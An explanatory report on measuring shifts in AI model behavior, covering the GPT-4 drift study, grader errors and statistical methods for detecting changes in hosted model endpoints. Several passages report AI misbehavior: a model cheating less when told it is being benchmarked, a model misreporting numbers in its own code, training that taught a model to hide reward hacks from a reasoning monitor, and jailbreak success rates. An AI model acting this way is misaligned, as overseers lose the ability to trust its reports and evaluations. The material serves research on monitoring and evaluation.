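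This fits Narayanan and Kapoor's distinction between capability, what a model can do, and behavior, what it does in response to a particular prompt. In their account, models gain capabilities during pre-training, the long and expensive first stage of training, which developers don't repeat. Fine-tuning, the cheaper training that follows, happens regularly and can bring capabilities out or suppress them. That was a fair description of models in 2023. In slides from that October, Narayanan and Kapoor (2023) added that users needed slightly different prompts to bring out the capability. However, their essay does not report a prompt that restored the June version's scores, so it is plausible that the ability survived, but they did not measure it.

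They also concede that the distinction does little to help a user whose prompts have stopped working. For someone who relied on "think step by step" to count happy numbers, GPT-4 had become much worse at that task.

### Correct code that failed the check

The researchers also gave the models 50 easy programming problems from the practice site LeetCode, asked for "the code only", and sent each answer directly to the site's automatic judge. The judge accepted 52% of GPT-4's answers in March and 10% in June. But the June version had started putting three quotation marks before and after its code, which makes chat windows display code neatly. The judge tried to run those marks as part of the program.

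Narayanan and Kapoor complained that the first version of the paper counted an attempt to be more helpful as a failure and didn't check whether the code itself was correct. In the revised paper, Chen and colleagues removed everything that wasn't code from the answers and resubmitted them.

| Answers accepted by the judge | March | June |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, as written | 52% | 10% |
| GPT-4, extra text removed | 52% | 70% |
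| GPT-3.5, as written | 22% | 2% |
| GPT-3.5, extra text removed | 46% | 48% |

GPT-4's June answers score either 10% or 70% depending on how they are graded, so the update looks like either a fall of 42 points or a rise of 18. The rise is less certain than the fall because, with 50 problems, its standard error is almost 10 points.

Which figure to use depends on how the answers are used. For a developer whose program runs the model's output directly, the failure is real, and Chen and colleagues point out that such a change is hard to spot inside a larger piece of software. Someone who copies code out of a chat window is probably better off after the change. The value of f in the failure-rate formula is different for each of these users.

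Formatting can also make an update look better than it was. The researchers ran GPT-4 inside an agent built with LangChain, a software framework, which searched Wikipedia to answer questions. The share of exactly correct answers rose from 1.2% in March to 37.8% in June. In the example they examined, the March version had found the right answer but hadn't written it in the format LangChain expected, so the agent returned an error message. Some of the improvement therefore came from the June version matching the expected format better, though one example isn't enough to estimate how much.

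The most extreme case is a test of following instructions. GPT-4 had to answer yes or no in square brackets, and its success rate fell from 99.5% to 0.5%. The June version used the brackets but consistently capitalized the first letter. A check that ignored capitals would presumably have shown almost no change.

### Fewer answers to sensitive questions

The researchers wrote 100 sensitive questions that a chatbot is not supposed to answer directly. GPT-4 answered 21% of them in March and 5% in June, a drop too large to put down to chance. Automatic checks can't explain the change, because the researchers labeled these answers by hand. When they put the same questions inside a well-known jailbreak, a prompt that asks the model to play an amoral character, GPT-4's rate fell from 78% in March to 31% in June. GPT-3.5 still answered 96% of the questions with the jailbreak.

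Fewer answers to these questions are an improvement, even though the assistant would look less helpful if we only counted refusals. It is harder to say whether the same applies to opinion polls. GPT-4 answered 97.6% of 1,506 survey questions in March and only 22.1% in June, often explaining that an AI has no personal opinions. A researcher studying political bias in language models would have lost most of the data, while a developer who doesn't want a chatbot to take sides would have been pleased.

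Chen and colleagues suspect that OpenAI added a stronger "safety layer" in June, but from outside they could not tell whether that meant new weights or a separate filter. They also noticed that in March GPT-4 typically explained its refusals in a paragraph, while in June it just apologized.

### Two labeled versions

OpenAI openly offered the March and June versions as separate snapshots, which are dated model names that are each supposed to keep referring to the same version. The study therefore shows how much two versions of a model can differ. It is not evidence that OpenAI changed a model without telling anyone, although people often cite it that way. VentureBeat reported at the time that OpenAI's Logan Kilpatrick had denied that the company changed the models behind its endpoints without notice.

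The versions did differ by more than random variation. GPT-3.5 gave a different answer to 27% of the survey questions in June than in March. When the researchers ran the same version twice, only 2.8% of answers differed for the March version and 7.0% for the June version. Average scores can hide this kind of change. GPT-4's accuracy on questions from the US medical licensing exam fell only from 86.6% to 82.4%, but 12.2% of its answers changed. Some of the changes corrected earlier mistakes, and others introduced new ones.

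The researchers made more modest claims than the headlines did. Zou told Scientific American that it was "very difficult to say" whether the models were getting better or worse in general. He told Fortune (2023) that the main message was that such drifts happen and people need to monitor for them. Zaharia confirmed to the critics that the team was not accusing OpenAI of making GPT-4 worse on purpose. A later workshop paper by Chen, Zaharia and Zou, *Analyzing ChatGPT’s Behavior Shifts Over Time*, covers only math and code and uses the 84% and 51% figures from the balanced test.

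GPT-4 changed a lot between March and June, and for some uses it got worse. The fall from 97.6% to 2.4% resulted mostly from the test. OpenAI acknowledged in July 2023 that performance on some tasks might have declined even though most of its metrics had improved.

### Why complaints are a poor measure

The study attracted attention partly because it seemed to confirm users' belief that GPT-4 had gotten worse. The programmer Simon Willison (2023) wrote that people were probably seeing more of GPT-4's flaws now that the novelty had worn off, and that the lack of release notes might matter more. Narayanan and Kapoor mention the same explanation for the complaints, but add that a real change in behavior could also have broken prompts that people had worked hard to find.

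The number of complaints depends on how many people use a system, how often it fails them, and how likely they are to report a failure. Publicity can quickly change the last of these. Suppose a million people use an assistant, 2% get a bad answer in a given week, and 1% of those complain. The company receives 200 complaints. If a viral article raises that 1% to 3%, the company receives 600, even though the assistant is no worse. Complaints are still useful for finding examples to investigate, but the company would get a better estimate of the failure rate by grading a random sample of conversations.

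### When the grader or the test changes

AI graders, like the one in OpenAI's replays, make mistakes. Researchers at Google DeepMind ran several such graders on a random sample of 50,000 user prompts and the model's responses, and warned that many of the flagged cases were probably false alarms.

False alarms are a particular problem with rare behavior. Let q be the true share of bad answers, s the share of bad answers that the grader catches, and e the share of good answers that it wrongly flags. The share it flags is then

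q · s + (1 − q) · e.

Suppose one answer in 1,000 is bad, and the grader catches 90% of the bad answers and wrongly flags 0.5% of the good ones. It flags about 0.59% of all answers, and 85% of those flags are false. If the grader's maker then releases a version that wrongly flags only 0.2% of good answers, the flagged share drops to 0.29%. A dashboard would show misbehavior falling by half in the week of the update, even though the monitored system had not changed.

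In principle, an investigator can estimate s and e from answers that people have labeled, then solve the formula for q. But when the behavior is rare, a small error in the false-alarm rate greatly changes the result. If the flagged share is 0.59% and the false-alarm rate is actually 0.55% instead of 0.5%, the estimate of q falls by more than half. Measuring the false-alarm rate that precisely takes thousands of labeled good answers.

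The software around a test can have effects just as large, because the model reads some of it. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) reports an experiment on two of Anthropic's models, using a task designed to tempt them to cheat. When a line at the start of the prompt told the model that the task was part of a benchmark of agent behavior, Fable 5.2's cheating rate fell from 34% to 7%, while the older Fable 5.1's fell only from 57% to 53%. The added line thus doubled the apparent gap between the models from 23 to 46 percentage points. A team that added such a line after testing the older model but before testing the newer one would see cheating drop from 57% to 7% and credit the whole drop to the new model.

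The experiment took a couple of days and the result is tentative. peralice also nearly made the opposite mistake about the grader. Fable 5.2's explanations made its flagged solutions look honest, so at first the grader seemed to be at fault. A closer look showed that the model had misreported the numbers in its own code. Anyone checking a grader's flags should therefore look at what the model did as well as its account of it.

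### Training that made shortcuts harder to see

Even a grader that stays the same can become misleading. A model may reward hack, meaning it exploits a flaw in how its work is scored instead of doing the task. Monitors that read a model's written reasoning, like the one OpenAI used on GPT-6 Astra, can miss this if the model doesn't mention it.

Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) describes a small training run, not part of any production model, in which the model was scored partly on its written reasoning. *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) quotes the measurements. During training, words related to hacking became 61% less frequent, while features of the solutions associated with hacking became 26% more common. The share of hacks that the model carried out without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

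A monitor that counted hacking-related words would have shown a 61% drop, which would have looked like a great success. Yet the number of hacks probably rose. If it rose by the same 26% as those features of the solutions, then for every 100 hacks at the start, of which the model mentioned about 89, there would be 126 at the end, of which it mentioned about 80. The number of hacks it mentioned would have fallen by only about 10%. The word count may have fallen much further because the model now discussed each hack more briefly or in other terms. The number it did not mention would have roughly quadrupled, from about 11 to about 46.

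In a similar run at Google, mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant after the developers hid the reasoning from the process that scored the model. This is good evidence that scoring the reasoning taught the model to stop mentioning shortcuts. The model's weights really had changed, but the monitor would have misreported the direction of the change.

### Checking the yardstick

If a team has stored the system's old answers and not just their scores, it can run a new grader on them to check whether the grader caused a change in scores. Suppose the shop's refusal counter gave a rate of 4% last month and a new counter gives 8% this month. If the new counter also gives 8% on last month's stored answers, the assistant probably didn't change.

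It is safer to grade both months' answers with both methods, as GPT-4's programming answers show. LeetCode's judge passed 52% of the March answers whether or not the researchers first removed the extra text, so a team that compared the methods only on those answers would have concluded that they were interchangeable. On the June answers, the two scores differ by 60 points.

An AI grader may give different grades to the same answer on different days, so the team should run it twice on the same batch to measure the variation. If the grader is a hosted model, its provider can update it too. The team can detect such an update by having the grader regrade a fixed set of human-labeled answers every week. The set should also include recent answers, because a grader that handles an old model's style well may misjudge answers in a new model's style.

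Regrading can't correct for a change in the test's own prompts or tools, because the model would have written different answers. The team instead has to run the old and new versions of the test on the same snapshot while it is still available. In 2023 OpenAI kept its snapshots for only a few months.

Some checks are useful even before anything has changed. Working out what a program that always gives the same answer would score would have exposed the problem with the 500 primes immediately. It also helps to report results separately for each kind of question. Publishing the raw answers lets other people look for mistakes. Chen and colleagues did this, and Narayanan and Kapoor thanked them for making the experiments so easy to reproduce.

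Any of these checks could have missed the problem in Google's training run. A word counter would find the same number of suspicious words in the stored reasoning every time. A second indicator, taken from the solutions, exposed the silent shortcuts.

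## How can an outsider detect that a hosted model has changed?

Chen and colleagues could compare two versions of GPT-4 because OpenAI offered both under dated names. Usually a company that rents a model has only one endpoint, and the version that answered last month's requests may be gone. The company can still send the same prompts every day and keep the answers. Because it chooses the prompts, a change in the answers can't be caused by a change in what its customers ask.

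A probe set is a fixed list of prompts used to detect changes in a model, and a behavioral fingerprint is a statistical summary of the model's answers. The company can take a new fingerprint every day and compare it with an earlier one. However, answers vary even when the model hasn't changed, so a monitor that required identical text would raise an alarm almost every time.

### Why identical requests get different answers

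Most of the variation is deliberate. The model computes a score z for every possible next token, and the serving software turns these scores into probabilities:

P(i) = exp(z_i / T) / Σ exp(z_j / T), summed over all tokens j,

where T is the temperature. If only two tokens matter and their scores are 2 and 1, the software picks the higher-scoring one 73% of the time at a temperature of 1, 88% of the time at 0.5, and practically always at 0.1.

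At a temperature of zero, the software takes the token with the highest score, so identical requests should get identical answers. They often don't, because computers round numbers. Suppose a machine keeps four digits and has to add 1,000, 0.4 and 0.4. If it adds them in that order, it rounds 1,000.4 down to 1,000 twice and ends with 1,000. If it adds the two small numbers first, it gets 1,000.8 and rounds up to 1,001. A model's scores come from a huge number of such sums. Providers process many users' requests together in batches, and the batch size, which depends on how busy the server is, can affect the rounding. Consecutive requests may also reach different GPUs, the chips that run most models. *When LLMs get significantly worse*, a 2026 paper on detecting degraded models, lists the hardware, the software framework and the batch as reasons one model can give different responses.

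Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025), in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, repeatedly sent OpenAI's GPT-4.1 the single letter "x" for two weeks and recorded the logprobs of the most likely next tokens. A logprob is the logarithm of a token's probability before any temperature setting is applied, so deliberate sampling can't affect it. The logprobs still fluctuated around their averages.

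These fluctuations are usually too small to affect the text. But if two tokens have almost the same score, a rounding error can determine which one the model picks, and everything it writes afterward depends on that choice.

### Testing whether two batches of answers differ

A monitor therefore has to check whether two batches of answers differ by more than the usual variation. Statisticians call this a two-sample test. Suppose the shop collects 10 answers to a prompt in March and 10 more in April. The shop assumes that nothing has changed, so that both batches come from the same probability distribution, and checks whether the answers fit that assumption.

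A permutation test can check for a change without assuming how answers vary. The shop computes some distance between the March and April batches. It then deals all 20 answers at random into two piles of 10 and computes the distance between the piles, repeating this perhaps 1,000 times. If nothing has changed, the labels "March" and "April" are arbitrary, and the real distance should be similar to the shuffled ones. The p-value is the share of shuffles with a distance at least as large as the real one. If it is below a threshold chosen in advance, often 5%, the shop concludes that the endpoint has changed.

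The threshold sets the rate of false alarms. The test's power, which is its chance of catching a real change, depends on the size of the change, the number of answers and the choice of distance. With three answers per batch, there are 20 ways to split the six answers into two batches. Swapping the two batches doesn't change the distance, so the p-value can't fall below 2 in 20, or 10%, and a test at the 5% level could not detect even a complete replacement of the model. With 10 answers per batch, there are 184,756 ways, so the lowest possible p-value is far below 5%.

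### Comparing whole answers

Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, developed a test that needs only the text of the answers. They asked models to continue 25 short passages from Wikipedia, in five languages, for up to 50 tokens each. To measure how similar two answers are, they count the positions at which both have the same token. The distance between an old and a new batch is then

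An outsider can measure how much a hosted model's answers to the same prompts have changed by computing (average similarity of two old answers) + (average similarity of two new answers) − 2 × (average similarity of an old and a new answer).

If two old answers typically match at 12 of 50 positions, two new ones at 14, and an old and a new one at only 10, the distance is 12 + 14 − (2 × 10) = 6. If nothing has changed, all three averages are about equal and the distance is close to zero. This kind of measure is called maximum mean discrepancy, and its rule for scoring similarity is called the "kernel". The choice of kernel matters a lot. A kernel that counted only identical answers would give almost every pair a score of zero, because two 50-token answers hardly ever match completely.

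Counting matches by position can miss some changes. Suppose a model used to answer either "red car" or "blue van", each half the time, and now answers either "red van" or "blue car" equally often. Each word is as common in its position as before, so the distance is zero. Real updates seldom preserve these frequencies exactly, and the test did well in most of the researchers' simulations. With an average of 10 answers per prompt, it had a median power of 77.4% against quantized models and models with a watermark, a hidden statistical pattern that makes their text recognizable. It had much less power when the only change was from 32-bit to 16-bit numbers.

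The test also detected fine-tuning on code, even though its prompts were all passages from Wikipedia. Training on one subject shifts a model's answers on others, so outsiders can use the same probe set without knowing what the provider is likely to change.

In *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025) independently tried the test on smaller models and their 8-bit versions. Its power stayed below 20% and was usually near 5%, which is chance level for a test with a 5% false-alarm rate. This is hard to reconcile with the original simulations, where only 16-bit precision caused serious trouble. Anyone planning to rely on the test should first measure its power on the kind of model and change they care about.

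Cai and colleagues also mixed answers from a large model with answers from its 8-bit version. When only a fifth came from the 8-bit version, the test again did no better than chance. If a provider first gives an update to a small share of its traffic, the change could therefore go unnoticed for a while. Failing to find a difference doesn't show that two versions are the same. Showing that requires a different kind of test.

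Later methods are designed to extract more information from each answer. *AgentProv* (2026) describes a rank-based uniformity test that reportedly had greater statistical power against the replacements its developers tried. But the auditor must be able to run a copy of the reference model, so the test can't be used on a closed model such as GPT-4.1.

### Comparing the probabilities of one token

Estimating token probabilities from sampled text takes many samples. Suppose an update raises the probability of a token from 50% to 51%. To have an 80% chance of detecting the change at the 5% significance level, the shop would need about 39,000 sampled answers from before the update and another 39,000 from after it. If the endpoint returns logprobs, the shop can read the new probability directly, to within the fluctuation in the logprobs.

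This is the idea behind logprob tracking. Chauvin and colleagues send a very short prompt, the letter "x", and request a single token of output together with the logprobs of the 5 to 20 most likely tokens. They repeat this N times on each of two dates and compute each token's average logprob for each date. If a token is missing from one of the lists, they give it the lowest logprob on that list, since its true value can't be higher. The test statistic is the average absolute difference:

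S = (1/n) · Σ |ā_i(old) − ā_i(new)|, summed over the n tokens observed,

where ā_i is the average logprob of token i. Suppose three tokens had average logprobs of −0.5, −1.2 and −3.0 in March and −0.6, −1.1 and −3.4 in April. The differences are 0.1, 0.1 and 0.4, so S is 0.2. A permutation test then shows how often shuffled answers would produce an S at least that large.

One token of output is enough because fine-tuning and quantization usually alter nearly all of a model's weights, which slightly shifts its probabilities on almost any prompt, even a meaningless one. Longer prompts improved the results by only about one percentage point. The method would miss a change that affects only later tokens, such as a setting that makes answers shorter.

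To measure sensitivity, Chauvin and colleagues built a benchmark called TinyChange. They took five open-weight models (models whose weights anyone can download) with 0.5 to 8 billion weights each, and made 58 altered copies of each. They gave some copies 1 to 512 small steps of extra training. In others, they set some weights to zero or added random noise to all the weights. They mixed their test prompts with real user requests so that the batches would cause realistic fluctuations.

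They scored each method by its AUC, the probability that a comparison with an altered copy gives a larger test statistic than a comparison of the original with itself. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect.

| Method | What it compares | AUC on TinyChange | Yearly cost of hourly sampling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logprob tracking | Logprobs of one token | 0.915 | $0.14 |
| Algebra questions | Scores on 100 multiple-choice questions | 0.878 | $332 |
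| Model Equality Testing | Answers of up to 50 tokens | 0.670 | $146 |

The costs are based on GPT-4.1's prices and cover one answer per prompt per hour, so at that price it would take 10 hours to collect the 10 new answers per prompt that each test used. Logprob tracking is more than 2,000 times cheaper than the algebra questions, but it isn't certain that it is more accurate overall, because their confidence intervals (0.864 to 0.958 for logprob tracking and 0.802 to 0.944 for the algebra questions) overlap considerably.

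Logprob tracking could also detect much smaller changes. It was reliable when about one weight in a thousand had been set to zero, while Model Equality Testing was reliable only when half the weights had been. Changes made with LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that trains only a small set of added numbers, were hard for all the methods to detect. In one small model, a single LoRA step moved the weights about 3,000 times less than a step of ordinary fine-tuning.

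The main drawback is that most endpoints don't return logprobs. When Chauvin and colleagues tried 710 endpoints on OpenRouter, a service that gives access to many providers' models, only 23% returned them. Cai and colleagues' March 2025 survey lists Anthropic and Amazon's Bedrock service among those that returned none. Providers can also tighten access over time. In September 2025, OpenAI began requiring at least 16 tokens of output from GPT-4.1 models on OpenRouter, which makes one-token probes impossible there.

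### Prompts on which two tokens tie

*Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) introduces B3IT, a method that achieves similar sensitivity from text alone. It uses "border inputs", which are prompts on which the model's two highest-scoring next tokens are practically tied. At a very low temperature, the model outputs each of the two about half the time. If an update moves one score even slightly ahead, the model will output that token almost every time.

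Suppose the temperature is 0.01 and an update widens the gap between the two scores by 0.05. On a border input, the gap goes from 0 to 0.05, and the leading token's probability jumps from 50% to 99.3%. On a prompt where the gap was already 2, the leading token's probability stays at practically 100%, so the update is invisible. At a temperature of 1, the leading token's probability on the border input would have risen only from 50% to 51.2%.

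The researchers express this as a signal-to-noise ratio. If only two tokens matter, their formula reduces to

SNR² = p(1 − p) · (δ / T)²,

where p is the probability of one of the tokens, δ is the small change in the gap, and T is the temperature. With a tie, p(1 − p) stays at ¼ while δ/T grows without limit as the temperature approaches zero. Without a tie, p(1 − p) shrinks exponentially, much faster than (δ/T)² grows, and the ratio falls to zero. The researchers call this abrupt split a phase transition, after the sudden changes in physics such as freezing.

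Rounding and run-to-run variation make ties between two scores common enough to find by trial and error, although in theory exact ties should almost never occur. B3IT sends many one-token prompts three times each at temperature zero and keeps those that get more than one answer, called border inputs. It found at least one on 78% of 131 commercial endpoints. B3IT then records 50 answers to each selected prompt as a reference, and later sends each prompt three more times to check for a change.

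Three answers per prompt is a very small sample. If two tokens are exactly tied, the chance that all three answers are the same is 2 × (½)³ = 25%, even if the model has not changed. A monitor that used one such prompt and raised an alarm whenever a token went missing would give a false alarm 25% of the time. If it used five such prompts and raised an alarm when any of them lost a token, the false alarm rate would be 76%.

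B3IT averages the difference between new and reference answers over five prompts. After a real change, most or all of the ties tend to break together, while chance alone would make all five prompts look broken only 0.25⁵ ≈ 0.1% of the time. Requiring all five to break would miss changes that break only some of the ties, so the operator has to choose an intermediate threshold.

With five prompts and three answers each, B3IT reached an AUC of 0.9 for $2.2 a year. This pays for 15 requests an hour, so each request costs about as much as in logprob tracking. Model Equality Testing came close, with 0.88, only when the researchers ran it at temperature zero and spent $67 a year. These scores aren't directly comparable with the 0.915 for logprob tracking on the original five models, because they come from nine models and a wider range of changes, including much smaller ones.

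Border inputs are specific to one model. Leshin and colleagues point out that the monitor may need to search for new ones after a change has broken the ties.

### Adding up evidence over time

A test that is reliable when run once can still raise many false alarms when run every hour. With a 5% false-alarm rate, hourly testing would produce about 438 false alarms a year on an endpoint that never changed. Even the 0.1% rate from the five tied prompts would produce about nine.

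One remedy is to make each test stricter with the Bonferroni correction, which divides the acceptable false-alarm rate by the number of tests. Gao and colleagues used it when they tested endpoints with three different sets of prompts. For a year of hourly tests (8,760), the threshold would fall from 5% to about 0.0006%. A permutation test would need well over 100,000 shuffles to produce a p-value that small. With such a strict threshold, the monitor would also miss many real changes.

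The live-endpoint tests of logprob tracking and B3IT used simpler rules. The logprob test compared the latest 24 hourly answers with the 24 before them, and flagged a change only if S was above 1.0 and at least 12 standard deviations above its recent average. An S of 1.0 means that token probabilities have typically changed by a factor of about 2.7. This rule keeps false alarms rare but gives up much of the sensitivity that the method showed in the laboratory. It would have flagged nothing in the example above, where S was 0.2. The B3IT test counted a change only if the new pattern lasted at least four days.

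Stability Monitor, the system that Leshin and colleagues built, accumulates evidence instead. Each fingerprint takes 800 short requests. An embedding model, which represents texts as lists of numbers so that similar texts end up close together, converts every answer into a point. For each prompt, the system then computes the energy distance between the old and new points:

An outsider can measure the difference between the old and new points by taking twice the average distance between an old and a new point, then subtracting both the average distance between two old points and the average distance between two new points.

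This has the same structure as the formula in Model Equality Testing, but uses distances instead of similarities. The system adds up the results for all prompts and gets a p-value from a permutation test. It compares each new fingerprint with the same baseline and converts the series of p-values into "e-values", numbers that would each average at most 1 if nothing had changed. If the monitor multiplies successive e-values, the chance that the product ever reaches 20 on an unchanged endpoint is at most 1 in 20, no matter how long monitoring continues.

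One standard conversion is e = 1/(2√p). A p-value of 0.1, which isn't significant on its own, becomes 1.58. Seven such results in a row multiply to about 25 and would trigger an alarm. A p-value of 0.5 becomes 0.71 and lowers the product. The guarantee holds only if each comparison is fair given the earlier ones, which is doubtful if they all use the same baseline. A baseline that was unusual by chance would make every later fingerprint look suspicious, so it is worth collecting extra answers for the baseline.

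Leshin and colleagues tested the system by changing a model on their own server while it took hourly fingerprints. It detected a new model family, a new version, different inference software and 8-bit quantization at the next fingerprint. It needed 18 fingerprints to detect a drop in temperature from 0.7 to 0.6. Each change caused exactly one alarm, which is a good sign, but they give no false-alarm rate, and a handful of changes can't establish one.

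A fixed baseline also helps detect gradual changes. If a provider moves its traffic to new hardware over several weeks, results from neighboring days may look almost the same while their distance from the baseline keeps growing. Some endpoints, however, are always unstable, so *Ventor-QTest* (2026) measures differences within a period of testing separately from drift between runs. The two measures can rank the same endpoints differently, so a customer who wants consistent answers might choose a different provider from one who wants to be as close as possible to the original model.

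None of these distances measures harm. Gao and colleagues compared endpoints on a programming test and found only a moderate correlation between distance and difference in accuracy (R² = 0.39). Some pairs of endpoints were far apart because they failed in different ways. An alarm justifies rerunning the more expensive tests of accuracy and safety, which can show whether the change matters.

### Recognizing a model is a different task

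Other researchers use "fingerprinting" to mean identifying which known model is behind a service. LLMmap, by Pasquini, Kornaropoulos and Ateniese (2025), sends eight handwritten queries and uses a trained classifier to match the answers to one of 42 models. LLMmap's designers deliberately chose queries that are insensitive to small changes in a model, as Chauvin and colleagues explain in their paper on logprob tracking. An identification tool should still recognize Llama after some extra training or with a different system prompt, but a change detector should react to these differences.

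In Cai and colleagues' experiments, classifiers scored close to 50% when they had to distinguish a model from its own 8-bit version, although earlier work found that such classifiers can tell different models apart about 98% of the time. Asking a model what it is doesn't help either. Models often correctly named their family and developer, but they reliably answered fewer than 5% of questions about their size or precision, and a system prompt could make them claim to be something else.

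System prompts generally make it harder to identify a model. *AdaptPrint* (Li, Zhang and Meng, 2026) addresses this by starting from the service's own answers and comparing how candidate models respond to or continue them. With 27 candidates and 18 system prompts, its first guess was right 80.6% of the time. That is impressive for a service with hidden instructions, but it would be a poor way to monitor one endpoint, because a wrong guess could easily look like a change of model.

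Conversely, *What the Middleman Delivers* (2026) notes that tracking border inputs can show a departure from the baseline without establishing which model the baseline was. If a provider had kept serving the same wrong model since the first day, B3IT would detect no change.

### Why a fingerprint doesn't reveal the cause

All four detection methods compare answers, which depend on the whole configuration. New weights, an added line in a hidden system prompt and a different type of GPU can each change the probability of the first token. Chauvin and colleagues do not try to distinguish these causes with logprob tracking. They think providers should disclose any lasting change that affects the outputs, whatever its source. TinyChange contains only changes to weights, so a good score on it doesn't show how well a method detects an edited prompt or whether the method can tell an edited prompt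 from a new model.

B3IT's border inputs can reflect both a model's weights and its serving stack. If a prompt tied at one provider, the odds that it also tied at another provider of the same model were only about 2.4 times higher than for other prompts. The overlap would presumably be much larger if ties depended on the weights alone. A broken tie could therefore come from a new model or a change in rounding.

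Miao, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?*, also try to identify the replacement model. They study relays, companies that resell access to other companies' models. Each of their five probes prompts a model to choose from a short list, such as letters, numbers or colors, because models differ in how often they pick each option. With 50 answers per probe, they could clearly distinguish 16 current models from one another. They identify a substitute by finding the candidate whose recorded pattern of choices best fits the answers. In simulations, five answers per probe were enough to identify the right model 98% of the time.

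Those simulations assume that the relay has replaced the model with one of the candidates. The researchers also tested unchanged models with different instructions or settings. With larger changes, such as a new persona or an instruction to prefer the last option, GPT-6 Sol failed the test every time. DeepSeek Flash failed at least 99% of the time after moderate changes such as a request for lowercase answers. In such a case, the method for naming a substitute would still return the best-fitting model from its list, wrongly implying that the relay had swapped models. Miao and colleagues acknowledge that their test alone can't show whether a discrepancy comes from another model, added search or tools, or the serving stack.

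Comparing results from several kinds of probe may narrow down what changed. *What the Middleman Delivers* describes testing a model on obscure facts, some of which it reliably gets right and others reliably wrong. New hardware is unlikely to give a model new knowledge, so a lasting change in these answers would suggest new weights or an added search tool. *AgentProv* tests which tools a model chooses when several would work, on the grounds that developers train such habits into the weights. But a system prompt can also change these choices. Occasionally the results suggest a more specific cause. On one live endpoint, the decoded tokens changed while their probabilities stayed the same, and Chauvin and colleagues concluded that the provider had probably made a superficial change to the tokenizer, the program that converts between text and tokens.

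*Black-Box Forensics for Conversational LLM Agents* (White, Jafari and Berg-Kirkpatrick, 2026) comes closest to separating a new model from a new prompt. One program used a few turns of ordinary conversation to identify which of six models was answering, with 98% accuracy. Another judged whether two conversations came from the same system prompt on the same model, even if it had never encountered that prompt. Its AUC was 0.77 for a single pair of conversations and 0.94 with 50 conversations per agent.

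When the two programs are used together, a new system prompt is a likely explanation if the model still looks the same but the conversations no longer match. However, the researchers mainly tested the matching program on changed prompts with the model held constant. They didn't test whether it could tell a new prompt from a small update to the weights. Providers make such updates, which might also leave the model recognizable.

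When a model's weights are public, an outsider can compare the providers that host it. If 10 companies host the same model and only one endpoint changes, the cause is probably at that company. If all 10 change on the same day, they may have installed the same new weights or inference software update. Leshin and colleagues divide each provider's distance from the others by the median distance. This makes a single outlier easy to spot but can hide a change that affects all providers equally, so the monitor also needs to compare each provider with its own history.

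The size of a difference is weaker evidence of what changed. *Token Arena* (2026) compares endpoints with the original developer's service on 1,024 prompts and labels them "faithful", "drifted" or "quantized or modified" according to how much they differ. But fine-tuning could produce a small difference and a single sentence in a system prompt could produce a large one, so the labels are better understood as describing the size of the difference, not its cause.

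If the weights are public, an outsider can also host the model, make one change at a time, such as 8-bit precision or a plausible system prompt, and check which altered copy best matches the endpoint. Zhang, Foerster and colleagues (2024) used small numerical differences between platforms to identify the hardware and software that a model was running on. Several causes may still produce similar fingerprints, and the outsider may not have thought of the true one. A provider could also defeat any of these methods by recognizing the probes and treating them differently from ordinary requests.

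Outsiders can't experiment with a closed model's weights and often have only one or two providers to compare. They can establish roughly when the answers changed and by how much, then ask the provider what it did at that time.

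## How often do hosted models change under the same name, and what does a version number fix?

In June and July 2025, Chauvin and colleagues asked some of the companies whose endpoints had set off their logprob monitor what they had changed. xAI and Fireworks AI didn't reply. Lambda and Nebius AI said they couldn't share details, and Nebius added that it makes changes regularly.

The monitor checked 189 endpoints from 10 providers every hour for more than four months. It flagged 37 changes on 29 endpoints under the strict rule, which counts only large shifts far outside an endpoint's usual variation.

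### How often the answers shifted

One endpoint watched for one year makes one endpoint-year.

| Provider | Changes flagged | Endpoint-years | Changes per endpoint-year | Endpoints |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fireworks | 9 | 4.1 | 2.2 | 14 |
| Lambda | 6 | 3.2 | 1.9 | 18 |
| Azure | 2 | 1.6 | 1.3 | 4 |
| Crusoe | 1 | 1.1 | 1.0 | 4 |
| Nebius | 7 | 8.2 | 0.9 | 36 |
| Chutes | 11 | 13.0 | 0.8 | 71 |
| xAI | 1 | 2.8 | 0.4 | 14 |
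| OpenAI | 0 | 6.9 | 0 | 19 |
| Hyperbolic | 0 | 1.8 | 0 | 8 |
| DeepSeek | 0 | 0.1 | 0 | 1 |
| All | 37 | 42.8 | 0.86 | 189 |

On average, an endpoint had one large shift about every 14 months. Smaller changes fell below the threshold, so the full rate is probably higher, but no provider confirmed any of the 37 large shifts. The shifts were unevenly spread, with three each at one Nebius endpoint and one Fireworks endpoint, and none at 160 others.

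Of the 37 changes, 34 affected open-weight models, partly because most of the monitoring time was spent on such models. If we count OpenAI, xAI and Azure as the hosts of closed models, their endpoints had 3 changes in 11.3 endpoint-years, or 0.27 per endpoint-year, while the other endpoints had 34 in 31.5, or about 1.1 per endpoint-year. This fourfold difference may exist because many companies can host the same open weights, which gives each of them a reason to keep tuning its serving software for speed and price.

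OpenAI's count of zero is probably not luck. At the average rate, its endpoints would have had about 5.9 changes, and the chance of seeing none would be e^(−5.9), or 0.3%. This assumes that changes are independent, which isn't quite right for endpoints that share a company's machines. The data are still compatible with a rate of up to about 0.43 large shifts a year (3 divided by 6.9, a standard upper limit when the count is zero). Azure, Microsoft's cloud service, had a flagged change on GPT-4o in months when OpenAI's own August 2024 snapshot had none, although the Azure endpoint may have served a different version.

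Chauvin and colleagues found changes at a higher rate with B3IT, a later method that uses only text. They checked 53 endpoints once a day for 23 days and found lasting changes on 8. That is about 2.4 changes per endpoint-year, but with a count of 8 the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 1 to almost 5. The two rates aren't directly comparable, because these endpoints were inexpensive, averaging $0.38 per million input tokens, and B3IT can detect smaller changes than the strict logprob rule.

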